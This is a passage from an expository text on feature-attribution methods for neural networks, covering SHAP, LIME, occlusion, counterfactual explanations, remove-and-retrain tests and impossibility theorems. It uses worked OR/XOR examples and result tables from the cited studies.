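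The theorem takes v(S) as given, but a network has no setting for "feature unknown", so researchers must choose how to define v(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the features in S. This is hard to estimate properly, so software usually fills in the missing features with values from other records, as if all the features were independent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list three common definitions of v: filling in from other records, averaging over records that match the known features, and using one fixed baseline. These can yield different Shapley values for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and ask researchers to report which choices they made.

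The exact calculation also needs the output for every possible set of features, which for 30 features means more than a billion sets. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, relies on their proof that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values if each variant gets a particular weight. LIME gives the most weight to variants close to the original, whereas the Shapley weights are highest for variants with almost everything present or almost everything missing. A SHAP score for one applicant therefore depends partly on how the model treats inputs that look nothing like that applicant.

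### Two tiny models worked by hand

Two models with two features each are enough to show how far these methods can disagree. The features x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, the input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

OR outputs 1 if at least one feature is on. Removing x1 from the input (1,1) gives (0,1), where the output is still 1, so the occlusion score of x1 is 1 − 1 = 0. The same holds for x2. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over both orders in which the features can be added. Adding x1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second leaves the output at 1, so its Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The Shapley value of x2 is also ½.

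The occlusion scores correctly show that neither feature is necessary while the other is on. Removing both would change the output from 1 to 0, but a reader who sees two zeros could easily conclude that the model ignores its input. This redundancy is common in real inputs. A film review may contain both "dreadful" and "awful", and deleting one of them may not change the prediction. The Shapley scores show that the two features produced the output together, but not that either would have been enough. A score of ½ for x1 does not mean that removing x1 would halve the output.

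XOR, which a single unit cannot compute, outputs 1 if exactly one of its two features is on. At (1,1) the output is 0. Removing either feature changes it to 1, so each occlusion score is 0 − 1 = −1. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over both orders in which the features can be added. Adding x1 first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and the same is true of x2.

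Here occlusion is more useful, because its scores show that the output depends heavily on each feature. They still don't show how the features work together. Two scores of −1 suggest that removing both features would raise the output by 2, but removing both leaves it at 0. The Shapley scores correctly sum to 0, the difference between the output and the baseline output, but a model that ignored both features and always output 0 would get the same scores.

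The loan refusal behaves like a third function, AND, which outputs 1 only if both features are on. The table adds AND and LIME's scores. These scores come from a regression on all four inputs, in which a variant's weight halves for each feature removed.

| Score of each feature at (1,1) | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| LIME | ⅓ | ⅔ | −⅓ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |

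LIME's scores fall between the occlusion scores and the Shapley values, and where they fall depends on σ. If σ is very small, LIME gives almost no weight to the input with both features removed, and its scores approach those of occlusion. If σ is very large, LIME weights all four inputs equally, and its scores match the Shapley values.

OR and AND get identical Shapley values, although turning the output off requires removing both features in OR and only one in AND. All the scores in the table are correct by their own definitions, but two scores cannot represent all four outputs of a function. Printing every output instead is possible with two features but not with 30, and a SHAP user cannot tell from a zero whether a feature does nothing or has effects that cancel out.

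In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as evidence that an eligibility rule had "no effect" on the survival results. They prove that this kind of inference is unreliable for a broad class of models.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what small change to the input would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They had European data-protection law in mind, and argued that such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the lender having to reveal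 or explain how its model works.

To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. It looks for a new input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues recommend calculating d by dividing the size of each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies from person to person, then adding up the results. A £1,000 change in income then counts for much less than a ten-year change in age. With this measure, most features also tend to stay unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

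The applicant with the new job has two counterfactuals: "If you had been in your job for a year, we would have approved the loan" and "If you had lived outside the district, we would have approved the loan." The applicant who owed 1.25 times a year's income has a different one: "If you had owed no more than one year's income, we would have approved the loan." Both applicants had an estimate of 0.73, but their counterfactuals show that the refusals had different causes. The method also handles OR better than occlusion. At (1,1), the search would find the only change that turns the output off, which is removing both features.

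The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues found this with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For each of five students, they searched for changes that would give an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search produced fractional values for race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The distance they recommended gave sensible results. For one black student, the prediction would have been average if the exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been white.

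That result is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students mentioned only the exam score, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race did not matter to those students' predictions, because a counterfactual describes only one way to change the output. Similarly, a lender could send the applicant only the sentence about the job, which would be true, and the applicant would never learn that the postcode had mattered too. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something the person can't change.

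Their method also treats the features as independent. The income example assumes that somebody could earn £15,000 more while everything else in the application stayed the same, but a new job might reset their time in employment and lead to another refusal. They accept this limitation because a convincing model of how such facts affect each other would be hard to build and harder to explain to an applicant. The problem is worse for photographs, because the nearest input that changes the output is often one that people can't distinguish from the original. Researchers already knew that the same search could fool image classifiers.

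### Which methods people use

These methods are between nine and thirteen years old, and most are still in everyday use. *XAI-Arena* (2026) includes five widely used explanation methods in its tests. Three explain single predictions: SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. The other two are global: permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values, and partial dependence plots, which show how predictions change on average as one feature varies. The standard settings have also changed little. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs LIME with 5,000 variants, the same number Ribeiro and colleagues used when they timed it in 2016, and Kernel SHAP with 100 background records to fill in missing features.

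Some of the best figures on the use of explanation methods come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms. Of those using AI, 81% used some explanation method, 72% used general rankings of feature importance and 64% used Shapley values. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, was the most common type of model, at 32% of all uses. Much of the SHAP analysis in finance is therefore probably about decision trees, for which SHAP values can be calculated faster, rather than neural networks.

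In medicine, the choice of method depends on the kind of data. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 of the studies it covered, Grad-CAM in seven and counterfactuals in five. But *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) counted methods in two earlier surveys of medical imaging, and Grad-CAM and its close variants were the most common in both. Bilodeau and colleagues list clinical trials, alerts in intensive care and cancer diagnosis among the applications of SHAP and integrated gradients.

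For language, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 experts from companies and universities. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. Several combined methods to get different kinds of explanation or to compare results. Fifteen people are too few to estimate how common each method is, but the ranking agrees with the other evidence.

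Researchers have also adapted perturbation to models that write text, which don't give a single score to track. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, removes words from a prompt, measures how much the model's answers change, and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does. This produces a heatmap of the prompt, with the most influential words in the strongest colour. The method only requires sending prompts and reading answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret, and Dehghani applied it to versions of GPT, Llama and Claude. However, the model must write a new answer for each altered version of the prompt, and the main experiments used 30 to 60 versions per prompt, whereas LIME would normally use 5,000.

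## Unnatural test inputs and unstable importance scores

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all score a feature by comparing outputs with and without it, so the score depends on how the feature is removed. In a photograph, it may be replaced with a grey patch, a black patch or the average colour of the training images. In a text, the word is usually deleted. None of these choices is neutral. For example, a zero in an income column means that someone earns nothing, and black pixels in a brain scan look like the empty space around the head.

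Perturbing an input often produces an unnatural one, unlike anything in the training data. Papers call such inputs off-manifold or out-of-distribution. Training reduces the network's error on the training examples but does little to control its output on inputs unlike them. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from text. To explain a verdict on "The movie was bad", LIME may run the classifier on "movie bad". If the output changes, the cause may be the missing words or the broken grammar.

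The effect can reverse a diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that an image network correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour changed the network's answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An occlusion map would mark those patches as evidence for a tumour.

These errors tend to favour one class, which Sridhar and colleagues call missingness bias. They measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on ordinary inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen features removed. Some shift towards "healthy" is reasonable, since a black patch sometimes hides the tumour itself. But the shift persisted when they avoided blacking out the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

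### Retraining after removal

One common test of an attribution method is to remove the pixels it scores highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy can fall both because information is lost and because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They took a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled images, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, and more than four-fifths of the original fall came from the unfamiliarity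 of the damaged photographs.

Their alternative is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The method under test scores every pixel of every training and test image. The researchers replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means the method was better at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues did this for 18 variants of gradient-based methods on three image collections, training five networks each time. For comparison, they included a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

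They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing those features quickly lowered accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until the informative features started to be removed.

Some of the best-known methods did badly on photographs. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining the model.

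| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Removing the pixels that gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both add random noise to the image 15 times and compute a gradient each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

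Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a photograph shows the same clue in two places and the original network used only one of them. If that one is removed, the new network can learn to use the other without losing accuracy, and ROAR gives a low score to a correct map. Hooker and colleagues recognise this redundancy problem and look for a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy has been removed. That helps to find redundant information in the data, but it does not show which copy the original network used.

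The reason the winning methods won is also in some doubt. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds without using any information about a network. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed a random half of the pixels, but 28.2% when they removed a single random rectangle covering half the picture. A rectangle may hide the whole bird, but traces of it remain everywhere when the missing pixels are scattered.

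Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. A blur uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet in one version it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in another in 74. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, had the same weakness. Hooker and colleagues had themselves noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the picture. Part of these two methods' large lead may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove. The ROAR results are still a strong argument that a drop in accuracy without retraining proves little, but the ranking of methods is much less secure.

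### Filling the gaps with realistic values

Another fix leaves the network unchanged and makes the altered inputs look natural. A second model can fill the gap in a photograph with plausible content, or software can replace an applicant's missing features with values from people who match on the known ones. Sridhar and colleagues object that such methods are often complex, tied to one kind of data and prone to adding artefacts of their own. Developers can also train the network on damaged inputs or redesign it to accept missing patches, but someone who can only use a commercial model can do neither.

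Their own proposal, MCal, takes much less work than retraining or redesigning the model. It multiplies the model's final scores by a small matrix and adds a constant to each, which takes six numbers for a model with two classes. These numbers are chosen so that predictions on damaged inputs match the model's predictions on the intact ones. They report that MCal competes with retraining and redesign, and sometimes beats them, on medical images, text and tables. However, it corrects a general lean towards one class, and the resulting importance scores describe the corrected model rather than the original.

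A less obvious drawback of realistic filling is that it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum show this with a very small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). A model takes two features, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. The input to explain is (1,1).

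Shapley values need the expected output for each set of known features. If neither is known, it is ½. If x1 is known to be 1, it is 1. If only x2 is known to be 1, realistic filling sets x1 to 1 as well, because no record has one without the other, so the expected output is again 1. With both known, it is 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives

score of x1 = ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼

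score of x2 = ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼

The two features share the credit equally, although changing x2 cannot change the output. If we instead fill the gap with values from other records, ignoring the link between the features, the result is different. When only x2 is known, x1 is 0 half the time, so the expected output stays at ½. x2 then scores 0 and x1 scores ½, as most people would expect.

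But this second calculation runs the model on (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur. That is harmless when the model is a known formula. A network fitted to these data would have been trained only on (0,0) and (1,1), so its outputs for the other two inputs could be almost anything. The table compares four models that give identical outputs on every input that can occur.

| Model's output | Scores of x1 and x2, filled from other records | Scores of x1 and x2, realistic filling |
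|---|---|---|
| x1 | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| x2 | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| x1 + 10 × x1 × (1 − x2) | 3 and −2½ | ¼ and ¼ |

Realistic filling gives the first three models the same scores, although they use different features. Filling from other records gives them different scores, but in the fourth row its scores depend mostly on an output of 11 at (1,0), an input that no real case will have.

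### The dispute over filling

Janzing and colleagues think that filling from other records is right in principle. They separate the facts about a person from the numbers someone enters into a program. The facts may be linked, perhaps by a common cause, but anyone can change one number without changing the others, and the program's output depends only on the numbers. To find the effect of setting x2, one should therefore let x1 vary as it normally does, without adjusting it to fit x2. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with realistic filling and used other records as an approximation. In Janzing and colleagues' view, the approximation was correct and the definition was wrong, so researchers trying to bring the software closer to the definition were making it worse.

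Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, arguing that running a network on impossible inputs is "garbage-in-garbage-out" and that two models which behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. In their main test, each record has 20 features. In 99% of records, all 20 are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy, and an explanation counted as correct if it gave the first five features the five highest scores.

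When features were filled in with values from other records, a quarter of the explanations were wrong with very little noise in the readings, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Realistic filling produced far fewer errors. Filling from other records caused errors because mixing the features of a record based on 0 with those of a record based on 1 creates a new outlier.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, which favour filling from other records. They used models that are weighted sums and counted a score as correct if it equalled the feature's weight times the distance of the feature's value from its average. Each side's experiment thus assumes its own idea of a correct explanation. Frye and colleagues judge scores by what made the record unusual in the data, whatever the forest computed, whereas Janzing and colleagues judge them by what the formula does with each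 number, so an unused feature gets zero by definition.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between realistic filling and filling that ignores links between features depends on the purpose. They trained a model on records from a lending website to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from filling that ignored links between features. Realistic filling had ranked some features highly only because they were correlated with ones the model used, and changing those correlated features did not affect the prediction.

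In their second example, they wanted to find which genes affect a drug response. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Here realistic filling found more of the 40, because the model relied on one gene from each correlated group, sometimes the wrong one. A biologist in this position wants to learn about the genes and has little interest in the model.

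Janzing and colleagues' definition is therefore better for someone asking why a particular lender's model refused a loan, because an applicant would waste effort changing a feature that the model doesn't use. Realistic filling can still help an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on information about a feature that developers left out. Chen and colleagues show that body mass index still gets a score in a model that predicts deaths without using it, through blood pressure, waist size and other features. But choosing the right definition doesn't make the network's outputs on impossible inputs more reliable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices bring serious problems, because one needs an extra model of how the features are related and the other needs unnatural inputs.

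Users may not notice when an explanation relies on unnatural inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley explanation. The kind they found clearest treats every missing feature as independent of all the others, which makes the problem of unnatural inputs worse.

### Writing natural sentences instead of deleting words

Text is well suited to realistic filling because language models are very good at completing sentences. LIME-LLM, the method of Mihaila and colleagues, replaces the words that LIME would delete. It chooses which words to keep, and a language model fills in the rest. Half the time the new words are meant to preserve the classifier's original prediction, and half the time to reverse it. As in LIME, the method then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on these sentences. Twenty sentences are enough for one explanation, whereas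 LIME usually needs thousands.

The researchers tested it on 150 short texts: film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. People had marked the words they thought justified the correct label. The scores below are the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking would give 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
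|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LLiMe also uses a language model, but has it paraphrase the whole text, which changes many words at once. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, probably because the language model's safety filters stopped it from rewriting them.

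Mihaila and colleagues emphasise the improvement over LIME, which ranges from 34% to 135%. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Nonsense inputs ought to push LIME's scores towards 0.5, but two of the scores are far below that, which looks more like a reversed ranking than noise. The gain over SHAP is 0.05 to 0.15, and the gain over integrated gradients is 0.02 to 0.06. On a second measure, which rewards picking out exactly the marked words, integrated gradients did better than the new method on film reviews and slightly better on the posts.

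A more basic problem is that agreement with people's markings only measures whether an explanation is plausible. A classifier may reach the right label through words that no person would mark. The language model has also learned which words make a review negative, and it is told which verdict to aim for. What it has learned could easily enter the explanation and raise the agreement with human readers, whatever words the classifier was using. The results show that natural sentences give more sensible-looking explanations. Testing whether those explanations are more faithful would require classifiers whose important words the researchers already knew, as Ribeiro and colleagues had when they first tested LIME.

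### Scores that change from run to run

LIME and Kernel SHAP both choose their altered inputs at random, so running either one twice on the same decision gives slightly different scores. Users can prevent this by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured these differences using a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel explained its predictions for 120 people several times with different seeds. The score for age typically changed by 0.09% of the total size of all the scores with SHAP and by 0.44% with LIME. The median rank correlation between two runs, where 1 means the features were in the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. This noise is modest, but LIME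 used 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, and using fewer would increase it.

How a feature is recorded made a larger difference. Patel left the trained model unchanged but rounded everyone's age to the middle of a range, using three, five or ten ranges. In one version with three ranges, everyone younger than about 41 counted as 29. The model still performed almost as well, with an overall accuracy measure of at least 0.910, compared with 0.914 before the rounding. Its predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, depending on the version.

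SHAP's score for age still changed by more than the seed noise in all six versions, typically by 2.4 to 59 times as much. Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in that score while their predicted class stayed the same. LIME's score changed by more than its own noise in only two versions, partly because its noise was greater. Patel notes that rounding changes the number the model receives, so some of the movement in the scores is a correct response to a different input. Shapley values must also add up to the change in output, which may make them move more than LIME's slopes.

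The order of the features barely changed, and the top three were typically the same throughout, so someone who only wants a shortlist could ignore the problem. But it matters when an applicant is told that age accounted for a certain share of the result, because that share depends on how the data is stored, which nobody would think to mention. A standard measure of the quality of LIME's fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every version, so it did not reveal the problem.

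Correlated features cause another kind of instability, which more computing time won't remove. If two features carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may rank them in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and extends the result to SHAP with realistic filling. In its simulations, switching the SHAP software to another mode did not help, because both modes ranked two features reliably only when the features' effects differed enough.

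### When methods disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision. Sarpong and Commey describe a 2022 study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. According to Patel, they also found that practitioners resolved such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

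Some disagreement is legitimate, as when occlusion and Shapley values score the inputs to OR differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is right, since the choice is between sets of assumptions. This is true of exact scores, but it doesn't justify every conflict. Two LIME runs with different seeds share all their assumptions, so the difference between them is error. A method that produces wild outputs from a network by feeding it impossible inputs is also doing its own task badly. A user who sees only two conflicting lists cannot tell these cases apart.

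When explanations disagree, developers can also choose the most convenient one. Work that Patel cites shows that they can even make a biased model look harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations.

### Scrambling the weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

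Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed because its maps looked much the same after most of the network had been randomised. The maps show crisp outlines of the animal or object, but an edge detector draws similar outlines without any network. A person judging the map by eye would probably take the outline as a sign that the network had recognised the animal.

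Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the results of these checks depended partly on the choice of pictures. If the object is the only thing in a photograph with much structure, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. Some of the original conclusions no longer held on simple tasks designed to avoid this problem.

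Alexander Binder and colleagues added two objections in 2023. Randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and the strongest activations there tend to keep a strong influence on the output, so even a perfect map should change only to some extent. They also showed that maps with no useful content can score very well, because random noise differs each time. Guided backpropagation's failure in Adebayo and colleagues' checks is still a good reason to distrust its outlines, and it did poorly in ROAR as well. But plain gradients passed those checks and did worse than random pixels in ROAR.

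## What changing the input cannot settle

Better sampling and more natural test inputs would remove many of these errors. But even an exact attribution may not show how the network behaves close to the input, how it computes its output or whether its decision was right.

### One score, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution method that is both complete and linear, a positive score does not reliably mean that raising the feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way. Nor does a score of zero reliably mean that the feature has no effect. A method is complete if the scores for an input always add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated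 gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns a choice between two hypotheses. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise or lower a lender's estimate. Under one hypothesis, the estimate rises with income everywhere within £2,000 of the applicant's present income. Under the other, it falls. The applicant sees only the scores and may use any rule to choose, including a random one. Specificity is the probability that the rule picks the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it picks the second when that is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem is then

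specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves ½ for both, and always picking the second hypothesis achieves 0 and 1. No rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than these guesses, which ignore the scores.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the applicant's value is 0, and the other applicants, who serve as the baseline, are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output rises steadily from 0.3 at −0.2 to 0.7 at 0.2, so both the applicant's output and the average over that range are 0.5. The other 80% of applicants lie outside the range, where the output can follow a different pattern. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal 0.5 minus the average output over all applicants.

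| Average output outside the range | Overall average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

If the output instead falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over the same range, its average there is still 0.5, and every line of the table stays the same. The score depends on how the model treats distant applicants and doesn't show whether the output rises or falls near this one.

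With more features, the proof uses models that ignore all but one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the same calculation. The proof also needs some of the baseline to lie outside the range in question, and a model that can change direction in a few places. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this because their outputs are straight pieces joined together. Attributions do correctly identify the behaviour of a plain weighted sum, which cannot change direction.

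The gradient, which uses no baseline, is more reliable than SHAP and integrated gradients for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature within some small enough distance of the input, while the other two methods can fail to do so however small the distance.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

One objection is that a guarantee has to cover every possible model, including contrived ones that training would never produce. A method could fail on those and still work well on the networks people use.

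Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result for very simple models such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, any complete and linear method gives x a score of (a − 1) − 0.75a, or 0.25a − 1. The score and the slope have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. They put the share of wrong signs between 25% and 50% for this family of models, including versions with higher powers.

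They also tested ordinary networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data about wines, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. This gave them the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict those answers from the attribution scores, using 40 cut-offs.

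SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables but failed on others. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables had learned fairly simple functions, which would make a local slope a better guide.

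The results for images are less worrying than those for tables, because each image feature was a single pixel and hardly anyone needs to know about one pixel. Developers routinely train networks like the ones tested on tables, and a refused applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. But SHAP is defined to divide the difference between the network's output and its average output among the features, and it can do that correctly while failing this test. The experiments are therefore evidence against a common way of reading SHAP scores, not against the scores themselves.

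### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to fix the question first and then run the model as many times as it takes to answer it. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. They can pick values at random within that range, run the model on each and watch for a change. This never produces a false alarm, since any change they see is real. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, the probability of catching a real effect in n runs is

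1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten features at once, such as ten pixels covered by a watermark. That many runs is practical for a single question about a small model, but not for every pixel of every photograph.

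Many practical questions are much cheaper. Trying another postcode takes one run and gives an exact answer.

For a feature with many possible values, though, the method relies on knowing L, the limit on how fast the output can change. Without that limit, the output could jump between any two tested values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that explanations depend on similar background knowledge. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction leaves possible. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is some smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is some decision tree.

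The SHAP scores for one input depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put any finite set of the remaining inputs into regions small enough to exclude all the inputs that affect the scores. It can then give that set any predictions without changing the scores. A tree of limited depth has only so many branches, so if the user knows the depth limit, SHAP does rule out some possibilities.

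Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the proofs extend to any finite number of them. Counterfactuals are a partial exception. If a program were guaranteed to find the nearest input with a different decision, the user would know that every nearer input gets the same decision as the original. In practice, programs search by trial and error, without that guarantee.

This standard is very strict, because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. Trained networks probably behave less wildly than their flexibility allows, and Günther and colleagues leave an account based on probabilities to future work. They also say that explanations remain useful for exploring data and finding bugs. LIME's patches of snow helped students find a real fault in the husky classifier, and these theorems don't imply that this was luck. But anyone with the classifier could check the students'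 suspicion by running it on more pictures, while an applicant who receives a list of scores and no access to the model has no such check.

### Two networks that always agree

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as the two versions of the loan network do. The difference can be much larger than in that example.

Two networks can add two digits correctly for all 100 pairs but compute the sum differently. Each has twenty inputs, ten for the first digit and ten for the second. In each group of ten, the input for the digit shown is 1 and the rest are 0. One network is a lookup table. It has 100 hidden units, one for each pair of digits, and each unit works like h1 in the loan network. The unit for 3 and 5 is on only when the first digit is 3 and the second is 5, and then it adds 8 to the output. The other network follows a rule. It has no hidden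 units and gives each digit a weight equal to its value, so 3 adds 3 to the output and 5 adds 5.

Replacing the 5 with a 6 raises the output from 8 to 9 in both networks, and their outputs also match for any other change of digits. A method that only changes the digits and reads the output must therefore give both networks the same explanation. Many researchers want this property, which Sarpong and Commey list among the standard axioms for attribution as implementation invariance. It requires that models that compute the same function get the same scores. A method that reads an inner layer, as Grad-CAM does, can violate the axiom, but it then no longer tests only how the output depends on the input.

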